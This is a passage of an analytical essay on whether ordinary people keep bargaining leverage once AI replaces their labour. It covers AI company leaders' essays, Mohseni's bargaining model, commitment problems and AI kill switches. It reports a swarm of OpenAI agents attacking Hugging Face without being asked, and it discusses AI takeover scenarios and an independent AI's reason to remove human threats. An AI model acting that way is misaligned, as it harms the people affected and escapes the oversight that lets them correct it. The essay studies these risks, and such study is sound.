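But Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry to drive automation too. Suppose two insurers each spend $100 a year on a policy and charge $105. One replaces its claims staff with AI, lowering its costs to $80, and cuts its price to $90. If customers will pay only $5 extra to deal with a person, the other insurer must dismiss its staff too or lose its business. Customers save $15 a year, but the claims staff lose their jobs. Since most customers are also workers, the same competition in every industry could leave them with low prices and no wages.

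Military competition between states can also change whom governments bargain with. In Charles Tilly's account of European state formation, kings bargained with their subjects because they needed soldiers. A government whose rivals have automated armies needs chips and electricity, so it has more reason to bargain with chipmakers than with potential recruits.

This objection is strongest where people are one input among several and a competitor can do without them. It is weaker for votes, because no candidate can replace the voters and still win an honest election. A rule that binds all competitors can also remove the penalty for keeping people. The dockworkers' contract, for example, binds operators along the whole coast, so none can gain an advantage by fully automating first. No authority can impose such a rule on countries, though, and each government may fear that the other will break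 an agreement. Kulveit and colleagues are therefore more convincing about armies and export industries than about local planning or elections.

### When rivalry works for citizens

People need several rivals to choose from, and those rivals must not all ignore them. Rivals can do so without any secret deal, as with Hirschman's phone companies. Before Democrats united against data centres about a year before the election, a voter who disliked them often had no major candidate to support. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes how Republicans such as Abbott began to change their positions after Democrats took up the issue.

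Switching also has to be easy. Suppose a provider of personal AI advisers charges $5 a month more than an equally good rival, but a customer would need $120 worth of time to teach the rival's adviser her preferences. She would have to use the rival for two years to break even. If the law made her old provider hand over what its adviser had learned, and switching then took only $10 worth of time, she would break even in two months. Moving house costs far more, which is why people rarely respond to a bad local government by leaving and have to rely on voice.

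Finally, the rivals must need something that citizens can give or refuse. Permission to build is promising because an economy run by AI would need more land and power than today's, even if it needed hardly any workers. But companies can generate their own electricity or build abroad, and a state legislature can often take planning powers away from its towns. A town also loses most of its leverage once the data centre is running, so it has to secure yearly payments, or a permit that expires, before construction starts.

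## What the heads of AI companies promise democracy

The leaders of some companies that need those building permits say AI can make people freer as well as richer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written the most about this, in five essays between October 2024 and November 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have published shorter visions. People can be rich and healthy without having any say over those who govern them, and these texts explain much better how AI could bring wealth and health than how people would have that say.

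### A coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but sees "no strong reason" to think it will favour democracy in the same way. He argues that AI can help either side in a conflict and is likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, so people who want it to favour freedom will have to fight for that.

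His plan, which he calls an "entente strategy", starts with governments. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of AI chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining autocracies would eventually be better off giving up the competition.

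The coalition would give democratic governments leverage over other governments. Citizens of the democracies would gain only if they could still make their own governments listen, and the coalition might remove one old reason for governments to do so. In Tilly's account, kings gave their subjects a say because they needed soldiers and taxes to fight their rivals. A coalition that won with AI would need few soldiers and might have no serious rivals left.

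Amodei describes how AI could help people under dictators gain power. Repressive governments survive partly by keeping people from realising how many others oppose them. Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, has written about how to overcome this. Amodei imagines everyone carrying an AI with a superhuman version of Popović's skills, which no dictator could block. But he later warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI could read billions of conversations, detect disloyalty as it forms and help a government stamp it out, which is a strong argument against relying on the tool he imagines.

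Amodei's 2024 hopes for existing democracies are more modest. He suggested that AI could help judges apply vague standards, such as "cruel and unusual punishment", more consistently, though he doesn't want it to replace them. It could also monitor courts and police for rights violations, and help people get everything the government legally owes them. He admits that these ideas are vague and may be utopian. They would help people use rights they already have, but a government would have to install the monitoring system and act on its findings. Amodei also expected citizens of rich countries to demand access to life-extending treatments, and their governments to respond. The pessimists doubt that governments will keep responding once they no longer need their citizens.

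### What changed in January 2026

By January 2026, Amodei had accepted much of the pessimists' case. He wrote that democracy rests on the economy's need for the whole population, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if people lose that leverage. He thinks the slow diffusion of AI will only buy time. He also doubts that comparative advantage will help much if AI becomes thousands of times more productive than people, because even tiny transaction costs could then outweigh the gains from trading with them.

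He also ranked the groups he worried might use AI to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party came first, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He called it "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to include the last group. Such companies lack a state's legitimacy, but they could use their products to manipulate millions of users.

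Great fortunes could have a similar effect on politics. John D. Rockefeller's wealth was about 2% of American output in his day. The same share now would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei can imagine AI, chip and related companies reaching a combined value of $30 trillion, with personal fortunes in the trillions.

His remedies include progressive taxes, philanthropy, and companies that debate policy without seeking political favour. He warns billionaires who oppose a well-designed tax that they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". This warning appeals to citizen leverage, since it assumes that angry people could still force such a tax through. They could do so only while elections or unrest threatened the rich, and the surveillance and drone armies he describes elsewhere in the essay could remove that threat.

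He is less sympathetic to bans on data centres, the form of leverage citizens used most visibly in 2026. He thinks the bans don't address the real concerns about AI, and he later described hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety. He may be right about the anxiety, but refusing a building permit can make sense even for people who mainly fear for their jobs, because the permit is one of the few things an AI company needs from ordinary people.

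### Rights against the government's AI

Amodei's clearest proposals for giving citizens leverage are in his June 2026 essay on policy. One would give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that action. A judge could enforce this right by dismissing cases in which officials had denied it. Access to an equal model may not be enough, because a government that ran the same model with a hundred times as much computing power could still find better arguments or overwhelm its opponent with documents, as the phone company did in the $400 dispute.

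He would also ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and require courts, legislatures and senior officers to oversee all such weapons. A court might hold an off switch, for example. These rules address the fear that an automated army would never refuse an order. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 88%. A single judge with a 90% chance of pressing the off switch would offer about as much protection, but the plotters would know whom to threaten or replace.

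People would have these rights whether or not they were useful as workers, so the rights are more relevant to the pessimists' worry than better public services are. But most of these rights would need new laws, and a government that wanted to use AI against its opponents would be the least likely to pass them.

### From "untenable" to "we must slow"

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet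 through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The reversal is smaller than it sounds. He already wanted to deny chips to autocracies so that democracies could use a few years' lead to build AI more carefully. He still wants to keep that lead, but now also wants the leading companies to limit their own speed.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He adds that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. More time would help citizens organise and legislators act, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to act on what the public decides.

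*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but it still rejects a pause. Such a law would give the public rules it could enforce through elected officials and courts.

In the same essay, Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top" already gives influence to people whom AI companies urgently want to hire. That influence would shrink if AI took over AI research, which Amodei wants to slow, although customers could still reward careful companies.

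### Altman's shares and Zuckerberg's assistants

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and shift power from workers to owners. He proposed making everyone an owner. The United States would tax large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and tax private land at the same rate. Every adult would receive cash and shares, worth about $13,500 a year after a decade.

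He argued that people who own part of the economy want it to do well. Ownership would align their interests with the companies' but wouldn't by itself give them control. He also suggested a constitutional amendment to set the range of the tax, mainly so that people couldn't keep voting themselves more money. An amendment with a lower limit would also stop politicians from abolishing the tax, a protection that Alaska's dividend formula lacks.

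In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that people have a lasting advantage over AI because they care about what other people think and do, and don't care much about machines. This could keep some human work valuable. If everyone spent a fifth of their income on services from other people and the rest on things made entirely by AI, workers would earn a fifth of all income. But if those workers went on strike, the owners of AI would lose services such as concerts and restaurant service, while their factories would keep running.

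Amodei is sceptical even about the income. When his sister had medical problems while pregnant, she found that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had a better bedside manner than her care providers. This is only one patient's experience, but it suggests that people may not always insist on human care where Altman would expect them to.

In his 2025 essay, Altman also says that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country. He expects a richer world to adopt a new social contract gradually. He doesn't explain why those who control the wealth would agree to one.

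Zuckerberg argued for individual control in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025). He contrasted Meta with companies that he said want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a "dole". Meta would instead give each person a superintelligent assistant to pursue their own goals. People could do more with such an assistant, but they would depend on its provider. They would also still need something to bargain with if companies and officials had assistants that were at least as good.

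### Keeping promises

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

This fits Amodei's argument that if one company stops, others will soon build the same thing. He has also defended flexible rules, because Anthropic found that some of its fixed requirements took effort but missed important risks. But a company loses least by pausing when it is far ahead. The old pledge would have constrained Anthropic most when rivals were close, and the new policy drops the pledge in that case. People outside the company could not prevent the change.

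The September promise about evaluators is easier to check. Amodei said that Anthropic had begun working with them by November. Altman announced that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI. Musk, who leads xAI, posted "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they developed.

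Evaluators can help citizens only if they can publish what they find. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study show that this can be difficult. Some secrecy is reasonable, but a company shouldn't be the only one to decide what to hide when its own conduct is in question.

On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company controls and monitors its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

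The Accord may well catch mistakes, and a board committee would find it harder to claim ignorance after a warning. But it doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, and the companies will meet to develop the standards themselves. The Accord is also voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), whereas California's SB 53 is legally binding. A company that ignored the Accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

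OpenAI's later proposal for sharing wealth was smaller than Altman's original one. Under the original, companies would transfer 2.5% of their shares each year, leaving existing owners with about 78% after ten years. The stake he reportedly discussed in 2026 was a one-time 5%, and only from AI developers.

### Who would hold the power?

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan for a democratic lead in AI is fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests. His main reason is that whoever won the race would probably lose control of what they had built. Amodei concedes some of this danger when he calls for a slowdown, but he thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, and that autocracies would keep developing AI if democracies stopped.

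China's leaders object that Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Washington. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese government has an obvious interest in objecting, but people in smaller countries could share the concern, since they would have no vote in the leading democracies. Amodei would let any country join the coalition if it met certain standards, and each member would keep authority over its own affairs. He also argues that a balance between several AI powers could leave each free to repress its own population. That is a reason not to rely on rivalry between states, but it doesn't give people in a country such as Malaysia a way to influence a coalition that controls the chips their country needs.

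In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a race towards better safety, and that this encourages others to join both races. He considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field, but says a leading company has more influence in moving others towards better practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could do this from second place, and Amodei agrees, but says its influence would be weaker.

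Several of these positions also suit Anthropic commercially. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and a coordinated slowdown could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork to sell shares to the public, and Quartz had read the January essay partly as a positioning statement. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check the arguments, but it doesn't make them false.

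Some evidence suggests that Amodei is not seeking regulation to shut out new competitors. Lawfare notes that he wants lighter rules for small AI companies, whereas a company with that aim would want heavy rules for everyone. The California and New York laws that Anthropic supported exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei's June proposal would also let the government block the release of Anthropic's own models if they posed unacceptable risks.

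Amodei writes that the people leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". He and his co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. He points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission, as a check on their power. The public doesn't choose the trustees and can't remove them.

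## When leverage can last: bargaining power and commitment

People would not have to rely on pledges from Amodei or anyone else if AI companies and governments lost enough whenever people refused to cooperate. A bargaining model by Mohseni shows how large that loss would have to be. The model describes people facing AI systems with their own goals, but with some changes it also fits citizens facing those who own or command AI.

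### The share people need

In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x and AI gets the rest. People's wellbeing is

u = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is the productivity of the resources in people's hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their wellbeing was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With AI, they reach the same level when sx = 1, which means that they need a share of 1/s. If AI makes their resources four times as productive, they need a quarter.

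An AI system that doesn't care about people will leave them a quarter of the resources only if it would lose more by taking everything. Mohseni uses θ (theta) for the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps if people stop contributing. The AI produces θ if it takes all the resources and loses human help, and 1 − x if it leaves people a share x and keeps their help. It therefore gains from cooperating only if x is less than 1 − θ.

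When people need a quarter, exchange alone can be enough if θ is below 0.75. If θ is 0.6, any share between 0.25 and 0.4 leaves both sides better off. If θ is 0.9, the AI would give up at most 0.1, and people would be worse off than before AI. These figures assume that keeping people able to work takes no more than a quarter of the resources. If it took 0.4, the limit on θ would fall to 0.6.

People can also threaten to harm the AI. Mohseni uses γ (gamma) for what the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of the most it could produce. The AI would rather give people any share below 1 − θ + γ than have a conflict. If θ is 0.9, people need γ to be more than 0.15, and if the AI is fully independent, they need it to be more than 0.25. But a fully independent AI would do better if there were no people to threaten it, so it has a lasting reason to remove the threat.

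Without either kind of leverage, people depend on the AI's alignment, α (alpha), the weight it gives to their wellbeing. At 0 it ignores them, and at 1 it cares about nothing else. Suppose the AI is fully independent, has all the bargaining power, and can use all the resources to produce 10 units of what it wants. With s at 4, α must be above about 0.87 for people to do better than before AI. If the AI can produce 100 units, α must be above about 0.99. The exact numbers depend on how one measures the two sides' payoffs. The threshold's rise towards 1 also depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, meaning it always has a use for more resources.

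### What Mohseni proves and assumes

Mohseni proves that these limits follow from the model, but assumes that AI will become independent of people and that people's threats will shrink relative to what AI can produce. An economist who thinks some human work will always be essential can accept every proof and still reject the pessimistic conclusion.

The limits also show only whether a good deal is possible, not whether an AI would agree to it. If people would lose half their wellbeing when bargaining broke down, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power could leave them with little more than the other half, even if it depended on them completely. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3% of them, but an AI that didn't care about people agreed to one in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges tested and are not probabilities.

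People's threats may weaken as AI's output grows, even if they can do as much damage as before. Suppose AI produces $1 trillion a year and people can cost it $300 billion. Then γ, the share of output they can destroy, is 0.3, which is enough if they need a share of 0.25. If AI's output grows tenfold, the same damage reduces γ to 0.03. But if people's own resources also become ten times as productive, they need a share of 0.025, so their threat is still just large enough. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only up to a point. A tax rate or a percentage of profits rises with AI's output more reliably than a fixed sum, such as the dockworkers' royalty of a dollar a ton.

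### From AI systems to the people who control them

When the other party is the people who control AI, α is how much they care about everyone else. Citizens can make them worse off through, for example, strikes, taxes, prosecutions, refused permits and revolt.

The test needs adjusting for citizens, because they have never had all the resources. If they received 60% of income before AI and their resources became four times as productive, they would need 15% afterwards to be as well off as before. The assumption of insatiable goals is also less convincing for human owners, who may be satisfied with a limited amount of wealth, than for a company or an army that must keep growing to match its rivals.

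The basic model measures wellbeing and leaves out political influence. Citizens with a generous allowance and no vote could pass its test, although Kulveit and colleagues would still call them disempowered. Mohseni extends the model to people who also value the ability to correct AI. When the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, these people do better than before only if it cares enough about them to accept correction. If the same reasoning applies to owners, people who want a say need more goodwill from them than people who only want an income.

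Citizens also differ in what they can withhold. In Mohseni's example, an elite making up 5% of the population has sole control of an essential input and needs no goodwill until θ reaches 0.92, while everyone else needs goodwill (α) of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. But Mohseni assumed that everyone else had less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If their bargaining power and losses matched the elite's, they would need no goodwill at a θ of 0.5 either. The example therefore shows how organisation and protection from harm could help ordinary people, but it can't show how unequal their position will be.

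### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which citizens get 60 and owners get 40. AI would raise output to 400, and the owners promise citizens 100 a year forever. Both sides would gain if the owners kept this promise. But once AI has made citizens unnecessary, the owners could pay them 20 instead. Citizens who expect this would do better to block AI and keep their 60.

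This is a commitment problem. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses it to explain why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. A country that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep today's terms, and no world government can force it to. Its declining rival may attack because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Before the First World War, for example, Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria and Germany had no reason to believe a stronger Russia would keep its word.

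A concession can cause the same problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. Powell (2006) shows that the same basic mechanism causes both kinds of conflict. Citizens also have reason to be careful about what they trade away, because a town that gives up its power to refuse data centres in exchange for yearly payments may later be unable to protect the payments.

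In Mohseni's version, people can halt AI before it becomes more independent. In one computed example, people facing an AI that didn't care about them halted it in 65% of the situations tested, even though some deal would have been better for both sides. With an α of 0.8, the figure rose to 86%, because people were already getting a better deal and had more to lose. It fell to zero only when α was almost 1. A moratorium therefore looks more reasonable than it would if we considered only the wealth AI could create. The result also gives AI companies a selfish reason to offer guarantees they can't withdraw.

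Fearon discusses one remedy in which the stronger side hands over some of the sources of its strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. An AI company could similarly hand over voting shares instead of promising future payments. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank proposals by how much control over capital they give people. A basic income gives citizens little control, a state fund gives them more, and personally owned shares generally give them more still. At the extreme, each citizen would own some equipment and have a "kill switch" to shut it down or destroy it.

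Kill switches would replace the power to strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also suggests an arrangement that would give people leverage like workers' power to withhold their labour. By Mohseni's test, if people needed a quarter of the resources and AI was fully independent, the switches would have to put more than a quarter of AI's output at risk. Owners would also have to believe that people would use the switches even if the people themselves lost income. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed system would be very dangerous. A switch that only pauses a machine would be safer than one that destroys it, and people might be more willing to use it.

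### Did the vote bind the elite?

Commitment problems also arise within countries. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explains, people often can't believe an elite's promise of reform because the elite will have a reason to break it later. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites solved this problem by giving more people the vote.

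In their model, a rich elite faces a poor majority that can threaten revolution only in some years. Suppose the elite would pay the poor 100 in a year with a threat and nothing in other years. If threats arise in nine years out of ten, the poor can expect an average of 90 a year and may accept the payments. If threats arise in one year out of ten, they can expect only 10 a year, so a payment now won't satisfy them. The elite can then prevent a revolution only by extending the vote, which lets the poor set taxes every year.

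Surprisingly, this means a well-organised working class may be less likely to get the vote, because it can keep forcing the elite to pay. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) notes that Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party he was competing with.

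Britain fits the theory well. Earl Grey, who introduced the reform bill of 1831, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The unrest before the reform included machine-breaking by textile workers and farm labourers. Yet after the reform, only 813,000 people in a population of about 24 million could vote. The 1867 reform raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. *Crisis without Collapse* also cites Aidt and Jensen's finding that extensions of the vote across Europe from 1820 to 1938 tracked signs of a revolutionary threat.

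The model's exact conditions deserve less weight than its general reasoning about promises. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to the paper, and according to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), it concerned the proposition about when elites extend the vote. Changing values and rivalry within the elite probably also helped extend the vote, especially to women, as Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge.

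Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that an elite can't take the vote back. They argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have formed parties. But France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. The vote can protect people when their power to revolt comes and goes. If AI ended that power for good, it is less clear that the vote would still protect them, because the elite might risk little by taking it away.

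Many democracies have kept universal suffrage through decades without a serious threat of revolution, which is good evidence that rights can outlast the threats that won them. But those countries still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so their history can't show whether the vote would survive without that need.

### Pensioners as a test

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, expects that people could live on retirement income from what they own, as long as everyone accepts the same law. Pensioners already live somewhat like this. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour isn't considered very valuable, and they see no law of nature that would stop these payments from continuing indefinitely. Taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats, so each has a reason to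 pay as long as the others do.

Pensioners have protections besides the goodwill of taxpayers. They vote, they often have legal claims based on past contributions, and many have working relatives who would object if they became poor. Workers also expect to retire. If AI replaced nearly all work, dependent citizens could still vote, and there would be more of them. But AI owners wouldn't expect to become dependent, and few citizens would be related to an AI owner.

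Rich countries spend far less on poor foreigners than on their own pensioners, even though the foreigners often need help more. Poor foreigners can't vote in those countries, and few taxpayers expect to become one of them. This suggests that votes and personal ties protect pensioners much more than a general willingness to support people in need does.

Supporting everyone might cost owners little. If there were one owner for every 99 other people, paying each of those people $20,000 a year would cost the owner about $2 million, or 2% of a $100 million income. Mohseni agrees that growth makes people cheap to satisfy, but replies that it doesn't give someone who doesn't care about them a reason to do so.

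Owners may still want stable laws to protect them from one another, and they might worry that taking ordinary people's property would set a dangerous precedent. But owners can respect each other's rights and still exclude everyone else. Slave societies, for example, protected slaveholders' property while denying enslaved people almost any rights.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Source of leverage | Key assumption | What would break it |
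|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | Employers and governments still need people's work | Firms and institutions change slowly | AI that speeds up reorganisation, or repeal of rules that slow adoption |
| Bottleneck work | Output depends on tasks only people do | AI can't do those tasks cheaply | Automation of the tasks, or managers who skip them |
| Writers, dockworkers and chip workers | They can stop something valuable | Employers can't replace them and the law lets them strike | Full automation or a ban on strikes |
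| Personal AI agents | Existing rights become cheaper to use | Agents are loyal and courts stay open | Opponents with far more computing power, or closed courts |
| Unions, protests and assemblies | People vote, strike or disrupt together | They have something to withhold | Effective surveillance and automated security forces |
| Defensive technology | People are harder to attack or coerce | Defenders keep up and somebody pays them | An attacker with a long lead |
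| Norway and Alaska | Voters control public wealth | Politicians still answer to voters | A majority that spends the money differently, or the end of fair elections |
| American public stakes | The public owns shares and votes | Officials use the votes for the public | Political capture, or a Congress that withholds payments |
| Building permits and elections | Companies need sites and politicians need votes | Companies and politicians can't get these elsewhere | State laws that overrule towns, or rigged elections |
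| Company leaders' promises | Leaders' goodwill and reputation | They keep caring when they no longer have to | New leaders, or rivals who promise less |

A legislature or a company board could end the last four even if AI advanced no further. The dockworkers, by contrast, are at risk from better machines once their contract ends.

### What the disagreement turns on

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 2,358 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about jobs and found that only 36.9% of the pairs contradicted each other. The disagreements were mostly about forecasts and what causes what. Guests on one podcast may not be typical, but optimistic and pessimistic views about citizen leverage can also be compatible. An economist who expects wages to rise for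 thirty years and a pessimist who expects people to lose their influence after that could both be right.

Whether people's leverage lasts depends largely on whether AI replaces them fully or only partly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares policies for three situations, where AI is only a tool, where it fully automates some essential tasks, and where it fully automates all of them. In Mohseni's model, people can keep leverage from their work in the first two situations, but only if what they contribute is worth more than the share they need. Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is. Measures of this dependence would be more informative about leverage than another exam-based test of AI models.

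The speed of change also matters. In Fearon's model, the declining side fights only if it expects to lose a lot of power compared with the harm it would suffer from fighting. A slow decline therefore makes conflict less likely, but it may also give citizens little reason to act early, as with the slowly weakening strike.

It is less clear whether citizens would be better off with many AI owners than with a few. Rivals bid up the price of what people offer, but Mohseni proves that an AI with no concern for people will never bid a share above 1 − θ, however many bidders there are. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) identifies a drawback of having many firms. When a firm replaces its workers, those workers spend less, and if there are 100 equal firms, 99% of the lost sales fall on the other 99. A union that bargains with its own employer can't correct this, because most of the loss falls on other firms.

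Competition can also put generous companies at a disadvantage. Suppose one company leaves citizens a quarter of its resources and a rival leaves them nothing. If companies grow in proportion to what they keep, the rival will grow faster unless it expects to lose at least a quarter of its resources in penalties. A regulator that caught the rival half the time would have to take half its resources. But a few owners could agree to take away everyone else's rights more easily than many competing owners could. *Polarization by Design* (2025) finds that cheaper persuasion gives a single elite more reason to divide voters, but that its effect is uncertain when two elites compete.

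People also disagree about how durable law is. *How to Count AIs* (2026) says that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Mohseni would ask who enforces those rights once people have no other leverage. Passing a law early, as *Position* recommends for its token tax, helps only if later governments can't easily repeal it. Constitutional protection and personally owned shares would make repeal harder. It would be better to test whether courts and voters can still stop a government that gets most of its income from AI than to count the rights on paper.

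Whether citizens' leverage lasts depends on whom soldiers, police officers and AI systems obey. Amodei fears that AI could help a state stop unrest early, and so do Kulveit and colleagues. According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, a loss of power would probably provoke revolt, as new machines did in nineteenth-century England. But the paper also describes a possible "AI-loyalist" bloc of people whose income and status depend on AI and who would defend it. Soldiers might belong to that bloc.

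If military AI obeyed every order from a president, the president would no longer risk refusal, but AI that refused unlawful orders could preserve that risk. Mohseni counts such a constraint as a form of alignment, so citizens who rely on it need to know that it works and that nobody can quietly remove it. Independent inspectors could check this, but a government that commands the army could dismiss them. Inspection would therefore have to begin while human soldiers could still refuse to go along with the dismissal.
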